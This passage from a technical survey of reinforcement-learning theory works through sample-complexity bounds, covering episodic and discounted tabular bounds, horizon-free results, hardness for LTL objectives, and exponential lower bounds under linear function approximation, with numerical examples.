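In the middle column, an error of 1 is about 3% of the best achievable return, which is 32. By the theorem's figure, a learner needs 9.6 billion episodes, or 960 billion steps, to guarantee this error with 95% confidence. A simulator running a million steps a second would take 11 days, which is long but feasible. Reducing ε to 0.1 multiplies the number of steps by a hundred, so the simulator would take three years.

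The last column has about as many states as an environment with a hundred yes/no features. At a billion steps a second, 10³⁴ episodes would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ years, or about two billion times the age of the universe. The number of tries per arm is modest in every column, so the total number of tries depends almost entirely on the number of arms.

The bound stops growing with S once the tree is too deep for the episode. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues then build a smaller tree and leave out the surplus states, so the bound contains the smaller of S and A^(H/3−2). With ten actions and 100 steps, the cap is about 2 × 10³¹, so the 30-by-30 image with its 2⁹⁰⁰ configurations would count for no more than that many states. The bound would still be impractically large. With ten actions and 30 steps, the cap is 10⁸.

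### Loss while learning

The same family yields a lower bound on regret. For K ≥ HSA, every algorithm has some environment, with transitions that change from step to step, in which

R_K ≥ (1/(48√6)) · √(H³SAK).

An episode that tries a wrong arm costs MΔ on average, so a learner that never found the good arm would lose K·M·Δ. Averaged over all the environments in which some arm is good, the regret is at least

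K·M·Δ · ( 1 − 1/n − √2·Δ·√(K/n) ),

where the last term allows for the episodes in which the learner does play the good arm. Here Δ no longer depends on ε and is free to vary. A large advantage is quick to find, and a tiny one costs little to miss. The worst case lies in between, at a Δ of about 0.35·√(n/K), where the learner still misses the good arm in about half of its episodes.

Dividing the theorem's bound by K shows that the average loss per episode is at least √(H³SA/K)/118. At K = HSA, the smallest K the theorem allows, this bound is H/118 for any number of states. For the large environment in the table, the average loss is therefore at least 0.85 after 1.1 billion episodes. It can fall to 0.1 only after 80 billion episodes, and to 0.01 only after 8 trillion.

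These figures come from different environments. In the worst case for 1.1 billion episodes, the best arm reaches the good state 69% of the time. In the worst case for 80 billion episodes, it does so 52% of the time, because a learner with that much data would have found the 69% arm long before the end. The theorem therefore does not imply that regret in any single environment keeps growing like √K.

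According to Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, Jin and colleagues' optimistic version of Q-learning has an upper bound on regret of the same order as the lower bound, and an algorithm by Ménard and colleagues (2020) has an upper bound of the same order for identifying a good policy. So for episodic tasks with changing transitions, no algorithm can improve the worst case in S, A, H or ε by more than logarithmic factors.

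### With a simulator

In the hard environment, the agent can already reach any leaf it chooses. A generative model would let it sample a leaf without travelling there, but it would still have to toss each coin hundreds of times. The number of samples needed therefore keeps the factor S × A, as in Kakade's lower bound for learners with a generative model.

Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, analysed the simplest method there is for such a learner. Draw the same number of samples from every state-action pair, write down the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities, and compute the best policy for the resulting MDP. They proved that, up to a constant factor, this method needs

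SA · log(SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²)

samples in total to find an ε-optimal policy, and that no method that fixes its sample sizes in advance can do better in the worst case.

The leading factors had been known since 2012, but only for part of the range of ε or with additional logarithms. Azar, Munos and Kappen's analysis of the same method, in its 2013 version, covered ε up to √(1/((1−γ)S)). With γ = 0.99 and the 1,111,114 states of the large environment, this limits ε to less than 0.01, while the return can be as high as 100. Later proofs widened the range but added logarithms of 1/ε or of the horizon. Zurek and Chen's bound holds for every ε up to the largest possible return, without either logarithm.

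The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor, but that factor is large. For the same S and A, with γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 3.3 × 10¹⁷ samples and the lower bound about 2.7 × 10⁹, a ratio of some 120 million. The question is closed in the sense that this ratio hardly changes as S, A, γ or ε change. Zurek and Chen did not try to find the best constants for their average-reward result, and the proofs do not show where the true number of samples lies between the bounds.

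Their lower bound also doesn't cover learners that use earlier samples to decide where to draw the next. For those learners, the best lower bounds have log(1/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), which in this example is 3 instead of 19. Azar, Munos and Kappen had claimed the larger logarithm for these learners too, but Zurek and Chen found gaps in the proof.

They also settled the cost for agents judged on their average reward per step, without discounting. If the environment's diameter is at most D, it is of order

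SA · D · log(SA/δ) / ε²,

where ε is now the permitted loss per step, and the learner doesn't need to know D. The lower bound holds even when the agent can get around quickly. With the large environment's S and A, their hard examples exist with a diameter of 45 or less. Every state is then within a few dozen steps of every other on average, and the learner still has to pay for all 11 million state-action pairs.

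The *span* is a finer measure than the diameter. It is the difference in long-run total reward between the best and worst starting states for an agent that acts optimally. The span is never larger than D, and it can replace D in the formula if the learner has an upper bound on it beforehand.

### States that reveal nothing about each other

The lower bounds depend on one step in the proof above: environment i differs from the blank environment in a single arm, so trying any other arm doesn't help to tell the two apart. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues state this step in full in their proof, adding up the evidence from every state, action and moment at which two environments differ. If the environments differed in many places, a visit to any of them would help to separate the two, and each arm would need fewer tries of its own.

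Darwiche Domingues and colleagues also give a variant for transitions that stay the same throughout the episode. It has no waiting state, and the good action no longer depends on the time step. The number of arms falls from the order of HSA to the order of SA, and the bounds are smaller by a factor of H (√H for regret).

The same reasoning applies to the states. Suppose the good action in the large environment worked in every leaf instead of one, and the learner knew this. Trying an action in one leaf would then test it in all of them. The learner would only have to find the right moment and action, so there would be 33 × 10 = 330 arms instead of 330 million. At 337 tries each, the full formula would give 111,000 episodes instead of 111 billion, and it would no longer depend on the number of leaves.

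In the original environment, where one leaf in a million is good, a learner that pooled its tosses this way would see the good action succeed 50.000003% of the time and mistake it for a fair coin.

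## 2012 to 2026: whether longer tasks must cost more

The exact bound for episodic tasks with changing transitions contains the factor H³, where H is the number of steps in the task, so a task ten times as long appears to need a thousand times as many episodes. A factor of 100 comes from the way theorists measure reward and error. The remaining factor of 10 arises because the transitions in the hard environment change from step to step.

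### Three powers of H

In the hard environment, returns grow with H while the permitted error ε stays the same. An error of 1 is 1% of the highest conceivable return in a 100-step task, but only 0.1% in a 1,000-step task. The longer task therefore requires ten times the relative precision, which takes a hundred times as much data.

Dividing every reward by H removes this effect. The total reward of an episode then cannot exceed 1, and the permitted error on the new scale is ε′ = ε/H. Substituting ε = ε′H gives

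SAH²/ε² = SA/ε′² (transitions that stay the same),

SAH³/ε² = SAH/ε′² (transitions that change from step to step).

The H that remains in the second line comes from the waiting state, which makes the good action depend on when the learner leaves. Any environment whose transitions depend on the step is equivalent to one with fixed transitions and S × H states, each pairing an original state with a step number. The remaining H therefore reflects the larger number of states. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a learner working from a fixed dataset cannot avoid this factor either.

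*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (2026) adds the same factors one at a time. Its learners explore before they know the rewards, which raises the basic sample requirement from SA to S²A. A chain of rewards at the end of each path then requires accuracy of ε/H, which contributes H², and a departure time that can take about H values contributes another H. The factors of H can also disappear outside tabular environments. *Optimal Horizon-Free Reward-Free Exploration for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2023) took an existing lower bound for environments described by d parameters, shrank the reward per step from 1 to 1/H and kept the transitions fixed, which gave a lower bound of order d²/ε² episodes, without H.

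### Discounted tasks

The worst-case bound for discounted tasks, SA/((1−γ)³ε²), also has three powers of the horizon. The factor 1/(1−γ)³ is a million at γ = 0.99 and a billion at γ = 0.999. Again, two of the powers reflect the size of the return, which can reach 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. If the permitted error is 1% of that maximum, ε is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second. The bound then grows tenfold, from a million samples per state-action pair to ten million, instead of a thousandfold.

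That tenfold increase appears because discounted bounds count single steps, while episodic bounds count episodes. It isn't caused by changing transitions, since the transitions in a discounted task stay the same. *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) makes the two comparable by counting a simulator's samples in batches of H. A million samples at H = 100 and ten million at H = 1,000 are both 10,000 batches.

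Suppose an agent leaves a certain state with probability 1/H at each step, where H is the number of steps in an episode. It needs about H tries to see one departure, and about 100 departures to estimate the probability to within 10%, so the number of tries it needs grows with H. But longer episodes also allow more tries. An agent that waits in the state leaves it in about 63% of its episodes, so it sees 100 departures in about 160 episodes, whether H is 100 or 100,000.

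### The open problem of 2018

Practitioners regard long tasks as hard, but after rescaling, the known bounds hardly depended on the horizon H. In *Open Problem*, Jiang and Agarwal (2018) wrote that the dependence existed only "at a superficial level" and suspected that the technical assumptions behind the upper bounds had hidden the difficulty. They asked whether, without those assumptions, anyone could prove a lower bound that grows with H.

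One such assumption was that no single reward exceeds 1/H, which spreads the reward evenly over the episode. The coffee robot violates this assumption because it receives its whole reward in the last step. An algorithm designed for even rewards can still handle the coffee task if all rewards are divided by H, but Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) note in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* that this multiplies the number of episodes in its guarantee by H².

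The other assumption was that the permitted error is very small. Upper bounds usually have a leading term such as SA/ε² and a second term that grows with H but only with 1/ε, so the second term becomes negligible as ε shrinks. For example, the bound for Zanette and Brunskill's 2019 algorithm, which did allow uneven rewards, has a second term that includes S^(3/2)·A·H^(3/2)/ε. With 100 states, ten actions, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.1, the leading term is 100,000 episodes and this part of the second term is 3.2 billion. The leading term is larger only when ε is below about three millionths.

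According to Zhang and colleagues, Jiang and Agarwal conjectured a lower bound of order SAH/ε² episodes, even with fixed transitions and a total reward of at most 1. A *contextual bandit*, a one-step task in which the learner sees a state, takes one action and receives a reward, needs on the order of SA/ε² episodes. If the conjecture were true, a task with H steps would need at least on the order of H times as many episodes as a one-step task.

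### The conjecture fails

Wang, Du, Yang and Kakade refuted the conjecture in 2020. As Li and colleagues describe the method, the learner makes a finite list of policies that contains a near-optimal one for every possible environment. It then estimates the value of every policy on the list from the same data, because samples collected under one policy also help to evaluate others. The length of the list is roughly H/ε raised to a power proportional to SA. But the number of episodes needed to evaluate the whole list grows only with the logarithm of its length, so H enters the bound only through logarithms. The method requires an exponential amount of computation, and its bound is of order S⁵A⁴/ε³, which is far from SA/ε² in its dependence on S, A and ε.

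Zhang, Ji and Du's 2020 algorithm removed the exponential computing. It is optimistic, like R-MAX, but instead of treating every poorly known action as a jackpot it adds a bonus that depends on how much the value of the next state varies. The agent needs on the order of

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, times logarithms that include H. For errors below about 1/S, this matches the one-step task up to those logarithms.

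Li and colleagues then proved that the logarithm of H was unnecessary, by using *stationary* policies, which take the same action in a state at every step. The coffee environment has 4⁸ = 65,536 deterministic stationary policies, however long the episode. But a stationary policy can fall well short of the best return. Suppose that staying in a state gives a reward of 1/H per step and leaving it gives a reward of 1, once. Over 100 steps the best policy stays 99 times and then leaves, for a return of 1.99, while a deterministic stationary policy either stays forever or leaves at once and gets 1. So the learner uses stationary policies only to gather data, and works out a step-dependent policy afterwards. Because it tries every deterministic stationary policy, its bound is exponential in the number of states.

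In *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) reduced the exponential to a polynomial, S⁹A³/ε². They traced one of the logarithms to a standard step in the proofs for optimistic algorithms, which adds up 1/N over all visits to a state-action pair, where N is the number of earlier visits. An agent can visit a pair up to H times in every episode, so after K episodes the sum can be as large as log(KH). Their algorithm first collects many samples of each pair, relative to how often any policy could visit it in one episode. After that, the total number of visits can exceed the initial number only by a factor that depends on K, S and δ, so its logarithm does not contain H.

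The most recent improvement is from July 2026. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved an upper bound on regret of order

√(SAK) + S⁸A³,

up to logarithms of S, A, K and 1/δ. The first term is the best possible even for one-step tasks. Earlier proofs could not reach it without a logarithm of H because the value of a state depends on how many steps remain. There are H such sets of values, and the learner's estimates have to be accurate for all of them at once.

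Zhou and colleagues used the fact that, when rewards are never negative, an extra step cannot lower a state's optimal value. Each of the S values can therefore only fall as the steps run out, from at most 1 to 0. If the values are rounded down to multiples of 0.01, each can change at most 100 times, so eight states produce at most 801 different sets of rounded values, even in an episode of a billion steps. Rounding every value can make nearly equal values look different and so exaggerate the randomness of a transition. The proof therefore rounds only the values far from the average and bounds the rest separately.

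The table converts these results into the number of episodes needed for an error of ε when the total reward is at most 1 and the transitions are fixed. It includes a 2023 intermediate result by Li and Yang, as Zhou and colleagues report it. The last column ignores constants and logarithms.

| Result | Episodes | Dependence on H | With S = 8, A = 4, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2020 | S⁵A⁴/ε³ | logarithmic | 8.4 billion |
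| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic | 5,760 |
| Li and colleagues, 2021 | (SA)^O(S)/ε⁵ | none | about 10¹⁷, if the exponent is S |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | S⁹A³/ε² | none | 860 billion |
| Li and Yang, 2023 | S²A/ε² + S⁹A³/ε | none | 86 billion |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2026 | SA/ε² + S⁸A³/ε | none | 11 billion |
| Lower bound | SA/ε² | none | 3,200 |

For any task of realistic length, the 2020 bound, which contains a logarithm of H, is by far the best upper bound. Zhou and colleagues read it as containing only one such logarithm, in which case H would need more than 800,000 digits before the 2026 bound became smaller. The later results matter because they rule out any growth with length as such.

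The dependence on S is also unsettled. For the eight-state environment, the term S⁸A³ is about a billion, so the 2026 regret bound is uninformative for the first billion episodes, when regret could not exceed a billion anyway. Zhou and colleagues do not know whether this term can be eliminated, which would make tabular reinforcement learning no harder in the worst case than a one-step task, or whether some lower bound larger than SA rules that out.

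### When length multiplies the states

S stays fixed in all of these bounds while H grows. In some tasks S grows with H. In the extreme case, the state is the complete history of the agent's actions, as in a program that writes a text word by word and whose state is the text so far. With A actions there are A^H histories of length H, and no two of them ever lead to the same state.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved bounds for environments with no randomness. If there are A actions and each episode lasts H steps, the number of steps a learner needs for at least an even chance of identifying an optimal policy is, in the worst case, between H·(⌈A^H/2⌉ − 1) and H·⌈A^H/2⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

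A simple learner reaches the upper limit. It tries a random half of the A^H action sequences, one per episode, and returns the one with the highest total reward. An optimal sequence is in that half with probability at least ½.

The lower bound uses a tree with one state for each history, where exactly one complete sequence of H actions earns a reward of 1 and all other rewards are zero. There are A^H such environments, one for each possible rewarded sequence, and the learner may know everything except which one it is in.

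1. Fix the learner's random choices in advance, so that its next action depends only on what it has seen.
2. Until it hits the paying sequence, it sees nothing but zeros. It therefore tries the same sequences, in the same order, in every environment where it has not yet succeeded.
3. After n episodes it has tried at most n sequences, so it has found the reward in at most n of the environments.
4. In all the others it has seen exactly the same thing and must name the same policy. An optimal policy has to follow the paying sequence with certainty, so this one policy is optimal in at most one of them.
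5. The learner therefore ends up with an optimal policy in at most n + 1 of the A^H environments.

If the rewarded sequence is chosen at random, the learner succeeds with probability at most (n + 1)/A^H. This bound holds however the learner's random choices are fixed, so it also holds on average over them. A learner that succeeds with probability at least 1/2 in every environment must also do so here, which requires n + 1 ≥ A^H/2. Each episode takes H steps, so the learner needs at least H(A^H/2 − 1) steps.

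In the tree with two actions and 20 steps, the learner needs at least 524,287 episodes. The 20-state combination lock also has one rewarded sequence among 2²⁰, but an optimistic agent fails at most 20 times because a wrong action returns it to a state it already knows. In the tree, a wrong action leads to another new state, and the agent learns nothing about the other paths.

The exponential growth in learning steps does not contradict the horizon-free bounds. Laidlaw and colleagues state that R-MAX needs at most S × A × H steps in an environment without randomness. The agent acts in about a million states of the 20-step tree, so this upper limit is 42 million steps, about four times the lower limit of 10.5 million. The number of learning steps per state-action pair is ordinary, but each extra step in the task doubles the number of states. The theorem describes the worst case, and Laidlaw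 and colleagues contrast it with their own measure of difficulty, the effective horizon.

### Goals without a deadline

A goal with no time limit can be impossible to learn with any guarantee, even in an environment with three states. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) studies goals written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Its simplest case is "eventually reach state h".

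The agent starts in a state g and has two buttons. One moves it to h with probability p, and the other moves it to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In a second environment, the buttons are swapped. An agent that keeps pressing the button that leads to h eventually gets there with probability 1, however small p is, and an agent that keeps pressing the other button never does.

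Until the learner has seen the agent leave g, it has no evidence about which button is which. The probability that N presses produce no departure is at least (1−p)^N. In that case the learner has to guess, and in at least one of the two environments its guess is wrong with probability at least ½. To keep the chance of failure at δ or below, it needs

½·(1−p)^N ≤ δ, that is, N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1−p).

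With δ = 0.05, this is 230 presses if p is 0.01 and 2.3 million if p is one in a million. The learner is not given p, so any number of presses fixed in advance is too small in some environment. A simulator does not help, because it would have to produce the same rare departure.

The problem disappears if the agent has a deadline and must reach h within H steps. If p is at most ε/H, even the best policy succeeds with probability at most ε, so every policy is ε-optimal and the learner need not know which button is right. Without a deadline, no value of p is small enough to ignore. If p is larger than ε/H, a departure is likely within a number of presses proportional to H/ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, 23H presses, or 23 episodes of uninterrupted pressing, are enough for any H.

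Yang and colleagues proved more generally that a learner can have a PAC guarantee for an LTL goal in all environments only if there is a fixed H such that the first H steps always determine whether the agent has met the goal. "Never enter the dead end" also fails this condition, while "stay out of it for 100 steps" meets it. They also ran several existing algorithms for LTL goals on the two-button environment and one other, and the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose as p fell.

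The result depends on the learner knowing nothing about p. A guarantee is possible again if the smallest transition probability in the environment is known in advance. Discounting also restores it, since a success far in the future then counts for almost nothing. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a general sufficient condition on the objective alone, which is that it be computable. This means roughly that a program can approximate the objective's value to any accuracy from a finite stretch of the run.

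### From 100 steps to 1,000

If a task becomes ten times longer, the amount of data needed to learn it in the worst case grows by a factor that depends on what else stays the same. The table shows this factor, leaving out logarithmic terms.

| What stays the same | Episodes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error as a share of the maximum return; transitions fixed | 1 | 10 |
| Error as a share of the maximum return; transitions change with the step | 10 | 100 |
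| Error as an amount of reward; transitions fixed | 100 | 1,000 |
| Error as an amount of reward; transitions change with the step | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Two actions, and every history is its own state | about 10²⁷¹ | about 10²⁷² |

Longer tasks take more episodes to learn when the extra steps add something new to learn, either because the rules change over time or because the agent keeps reaching new states. Otherwise, the number of episodes need not grow, although each episode takes longer.

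The hundredfold difference between the first and third rows comes from the choice of units, but that choice can matter to the person using the agent. If each unit of reward is a patient the agent treats successfully, a learner needs a hundred times as many episodes to limit losses to one patient in 1,000 as to limit them to one in 100.

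## 2016 to 2023: whether generalising across states removes the cost

All the bounds so far allow for environments where nothing learned in one state helps in another. People who train agents in large environments expect learning to carry over between states. They use *function approximation*, in which a formula or neural network with a limited number of parameters computes the value of every state, so experience in one state also changes the estimates for others.

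Theorists mostly study the simplest case, a weighted sum. Let Q*(s,a) be the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The learner can compute d numbers, called features, for any state and action, and for some weights θ

Q*(s,a) = θ₁·φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_d·φ_d(s,a)

holds exactly, for every state and action. The learner knows the features φ but not the weights. Theorists call this assumption *realizability*. It means that the right answer is among the functions the formula can express.

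If a robot's state is described by a hundred yes/no facts and it can take six actions, there are nearly 10³¹ state-action pairs. If Q* is a weighted sum of the facts, with separate weights for each action, then 600 weights determine the optimal policy. In linear regression, the data needed to estimate 600 coefficients doesn't depend on how many predictions one wants to make with them. Researchers hoped that the data needed for reinforcement learning would likewise depend on the number of weights, d, and not on the number of states, S.

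### One step and many steps

The hope is justified for tasks with a single step. *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* (Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári, 2020) describes a procedure for a learner with a generative model. The learner picks a small set of state-action pairs whose features give the most information about all the others, samples each pair many times, and fits the weights by least squares. A set of at most about 4d·log log d + 16 pairs is enough, or about 4,500 for the robot. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with d and as 1/ε², and does not depend on the number of states or actions.

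With more steps, learning is harder than ordinary regression because the learner observes only a reward and a next state, never Q*. The reward is a noisy measurement of Q* only at the last step. At earlier steps, the learner has to add its own estimate of the next state's value, which contains errors. Fitting the weights to such data can enlarge the worst error by a factor of about √(2d), and this can happen again at each earlier step. The resulting bound is about H⁵(2d)^(H+1)/ε² samples. With 100 features, ten steps and ε = 1, that comes to 2 × 10³⁰ samples, more than the number of states that 100 yes/no facts can describe.

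A bound this bad might only mean that the procedure is a poor one. But Weisz and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, any learner that guarantees a near-optimal policy needs at least

min( e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H) )

samples, where Ω stands for "at least some constant times". The cost is exponential in the number of features or in the length of the task, whichever gives the smaller number. This holds even with a generative model.

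### One action among billions

The proof relies on the fact that, when d is large, a d-dimensional space has room for far more than d vectors that are nearly perpendicular to one another, although at most d can be exactly perpendicular. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For any tolerance τ, d dimensions have room for at least e^(τ²d/8) vectors of length 1 whose dot products with one another all lie between −τ and τ. With τ = 0.2, the angles lie between 78 and 102 degrees, and there is room for at least e^(d/200) vectors.

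| Dimensions d | Nearly perpendicular vectors, at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 148 |
| 2,000 | 22,000 |
| 5,000 | 72 billion |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10²¹ |

In 1,000 dimensions the formula is useless, because it guarantees fewer vectors than the 1,000 exactly perpendicular ones that exist. The guaranteed number overtakes the number of dimensions a little below 1,500, and from there it doubles with every 139 dimensions added.

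In the hard environment, every action has one of these vectors as its features, together with a constant and a scaling factor that depends on the state. One action, a*, is special, and the unknown weights point in the direction of its vector. The features are the same whichever action is special, so they don't give it away. An episode goes like this:

1. The agent starts at the root of a tree, in which each ordinary action leads to a new state of its own.
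2. Taking a* gives a reward and leads to a dead end. The reward is about 0.53 at the first step, and the most it can be halves with each step of delay.
3. Repeating an action from earlier in the episode leads to the dead end without a reward.
4. At the last step, an ordinary action gives a reward of 1 with a probability of at most 1/(3·2^H), and otherwise nothing.

At the first step of a long task, with τ = 0.2, the optimal values work out to

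Q*(start, a) ≈ 0.2 + ⅓ · (dot product of the vectors of a and a*).

This is 0.53 for a* and between 0.13 and 0.27 for every other action, so a learner that misses a* loses at least half of the return. The rewards and scaling factors keep a formula of this kind exact in every state, as realizability requires.

Ordinary actions have the same visible effects in every environment until the last step. The chance of a reward at that step depends on which action is the special one, a*, but with 40 steps it is at most one in 3.3 trillion. A learner will almost certainly see only zero rewards until it happens to try a*.

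The rest of the argument resembles the tabular proof, with a blank environment where every reward is zero. If the learner draws at most a quarter as many samples as there are actions, there is some action that it will probably miss. The learner then cannot identify that action in the environment where it is the special one. With about 5,000 features and 40 steps, the proof shows that the learner needs at least five billion samples on average.

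The tiny rewards at the end have to be random, because without noise the learner could read off the exact values at the last step, however small, and solve for the weights. Weisz and colleagues cite an earlier result by Zheng Wen and Benjamin Van Roy showing that when neither transitions nor rewards are random, realizability is enough, and a learner need act suboptimally at most d times. With 5,000 features, that means at most 5,000 mistakes, compared with billions of samples when the rewards are slightly noisy.

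The proof also needs a very large number of actions, 72 billion in this example. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) reports that later work found algorithms that learn from a reasonable number of samples when the number of actions is a small constant, and exponential lower bounds on the number of samples when there are more actions than features.

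### Features that are almost right

Engineers can rarely expect features that represent Q* exactly. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, had already shown that small errors can prevent efficient learning. In their lower bound, total reward is at most 1 and the features represent the values of every policy, not only the optimal one, to within an error of order √(H/d). The learner still needs a number of episodes exponential in H, even if it knows all the transitions.

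A tree with two actions per state and one rewarded sequence, like the one in Laidlaw and colleagues' proof, shows where √(H/d) comes from. At each level of the tree, exactly one state-action pair lies on the path to the reward, and its optimal value is 1, while every other pair's is 0. If each pair has its own vector, nearly perpendicular to the others, and the weights for that level equal the vector of the pair on the path, then the weighted sum is exactly 1 for that pair and within τ of 0 for the rest. There are up to 2^H pairs at a level, so the formula for the number of vectors requires e^(τ²d/8) ≥ 2^H, or τ ≥ 2.4·√(H/d).

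With a million features and 100 steps, the approximation error is only 0.024. The learner still has to try about half of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences, as it would with no features, because any weights it might guess fit the zeros it has seen about equally well.

More accurate features help. Weisz and colleagues report that if every policy's values are linear in d features up to an error η, a learner with a simulator can get within roughly √d·η of the optimum using polynomially many queries, but getting within order η takes exponentially many. With a million features and η = 0.024, √d·η is 24, so the guarantee is empty when the return is at most 1. With η = 0.00001, √d·η is 0.01.

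Du and colleagues attribute the hardness to distribution mismatch. Regression finds good weights for the states its data come from, but here the learner doesn't know which states matter. With data from a suitable distribution, it could learn from a polynomial number of samples. They also prove an exponential lower bound for learners that represent the policy directly, even when a linear rule picks the optimal action in every state by a clear margin.

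Neural networks don't escape these bounds, because the functions a network can compute include the linear ones. Du and colleagues add that almost any way of extracting features has some environment that is hard for it. They take this as a sign that the problem may arise in practice, but that doesn't follow directly, because such environments could still be rare.

### A clear winner in every state

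In Weisz and colleagues' environment, the best action at the last step is better than the others by an exponentially small amount. This leaves open whether the problem becomes easy when the best action always wins by a clear margin.

With a simulator, generalising across states does remove the cost. The learner first estimates the last-step values accurately enough to identify the best action in every state. It can then start one step earlier, play the last step optimally and observe an unbiased sample of Q*, so errors don't build up from step to step.

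Without a simulator, the number of samples needed is exponential again. Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021), in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, prove a lower bound of 2^(c·min(d,H)) samples for some constant c. Their environment has at least e^(d/288) actions and one ordinary state for each. An ordinary action moves the agent to the matching state with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to a terminal state with no further reward. The special action gives a reward between 1/6 and 1/2 immediately and ends the episode. Every other action is worth at most 1/8, so in every ordinary state the best action is better than any other by at least 1/24.

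Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of the other actions don't depend on which action is special, so the agent learns nothing about which one is special unless it tries that action or survives to the last step. Each ordinary action ends the episode with a probability of at least one half, so in a 40-step task the agent survives on average at most once in about 550 billion episodes. A simulator can place the agent at the last step, where the rewards are an exact linear function of the weights, so roughly one sample per feature is enough to solve for them.

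In tabular environments, a simulator doesn't remove the factor S × A from the number of samples needed. When values are linear and the best action is better than the others by a clear margin, a simulator reduces that number from exponential to polynomial, because an agent without one struggles to reach the informative states.

### Enough data but too little computing time

Kane and colleagues report that when both Q* and the optimal state values V* are linear in the features, a 2021 algorithm can learn a good policy from a number of samples polynomial in d, regardless of the number of actions. Nobody had found a way to do the computation quickly, however, and they proved that unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a good policy in this setting, even with two actions and deterministic transitions. NP = RP would mean that randomised algorithms could quickly solve every problem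 whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists believe it.

The proof hides a logic puzzle in the environment. In the puzzle, known as 3-SAT, there are v yes/no variables and a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the aim is to find values that satisfy every clause. In the environment:

1. Each state is an assignment of values to all the variables.
2. The environment presents a clause that the current assignment violates, and the agent flips one of its three variables.
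3. At least one of the three must differ from the solution, since otherwise the solution would violate the clause too. Some action therefore always brings the agent a step closer.
4. Reaching the solution gives a large reward. Running out of steps gives a reward so rarely that a polynomial-time learner sees only zeros.

The optimal value depends on how many variables still differ from the solution. That number is linear in the current values of the variables, with the unknown solution as the weights. A polynomial of low degree in it is linear in products of a few variables, and those products serve as the features. An agent that quickly learned to act well in this environment would also have solved the puzzle quickly. (The proof first uses three actions, then replaces each choice among three by two choices between two.)

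The 2022 construction shows only that the computing time grows faster than any polynomial, because after enough episodes the final rewards start to reveal information. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, redesigned the game so that the learner receives the final reward with only exponentially small probability. Under the stronger assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time, the learner's computing time must then be exponential in about min(d, H)^(1/4). The best known algorithms take time exponential in about min(d, √H). If the rewards contain no noise, time proportional to dH is enough.

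Training a neural network is a computation, so these results apply to it as well as to the algorithms that theorists design. Even when there is enough data in principle to learn near-optimal behaviour, there may be no algorithm that can learn it from that data in a practical amount of time.

### Assumptions about the transitions

All of these hard environments satisfy a condition on the optimal values, but their designer can still choose almost freely where actions lead. Most of the positive results restrict that choice.

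A *linear MDP* is one in which the rewards are linear in the features and so are the transition probabilities:

p(s′|s,a) = φ₁(s,a)·μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s,a)·μ_d(s′),

where the functions μ are unknown. Take any function V of the next state, right or wrong. Its expected value after action a in state s is

Σ_s′ p(s′|s,a)·V(s′) = Σ_i φ_i(s,a) · [ Σ_s′ μ_i(s′)·V(s′) ],

which is a weighted sum of the same d features. The learner's regression at each step therefore has an exact solution even if its estimate for the next step is wrong, and this removes the errors that multiplied in the general case. According to Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, the best achievable regret over K episodes is of order d√K, ignoring the horizon and logarithms. That corresponds to about d²/ε² episodes for an error of ε.

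The assumption is strong because it implies that the table of transition probabilities, with a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, has rank at most d. In a tree where every action leads to a new state, the rank is as large as the number of states reached, so d must be at least that large.

But some enormous environments do satisfy the linear MDP condition. Suppose the coffee robot sees a black-and-white image of 30 by 30 pixels that always shows clearly where the robot is and whether it has coffee. There are up to 2⁹⁰⁰ images but only eight underlying situations. If the learner is told which situation each image shows, it can use 32 features, one for each combination of situation and action, and the environment is a linear MDP with d = 32. At ε = 0.1, d²/ε² is about 100,000 episodes.

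*Linear Bellman completeness* is a weaker assumption. It requires only that the Bellman equation turn every linear function for the next step into a linear function for the current one. Adding features can break this property, because the Bellman equation must also turn the new functions they introduce into linear ones. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, consider this a serious practical problem when the function is a neural network with billions of parameters and nobody can select the features by hand. Adding features never breaks realizability.

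A stronger form of the assumption requires the values of every policy to be linear, not only those of the optimal policy. The two forms are equivalent in one-step tasks. In longer tasks, the stronger form reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial, regardless of the number of actions.

### What the computation still needs

Polynomial sample sizes came first for most of these assumptions, and polynomial computing time is still incomplete.

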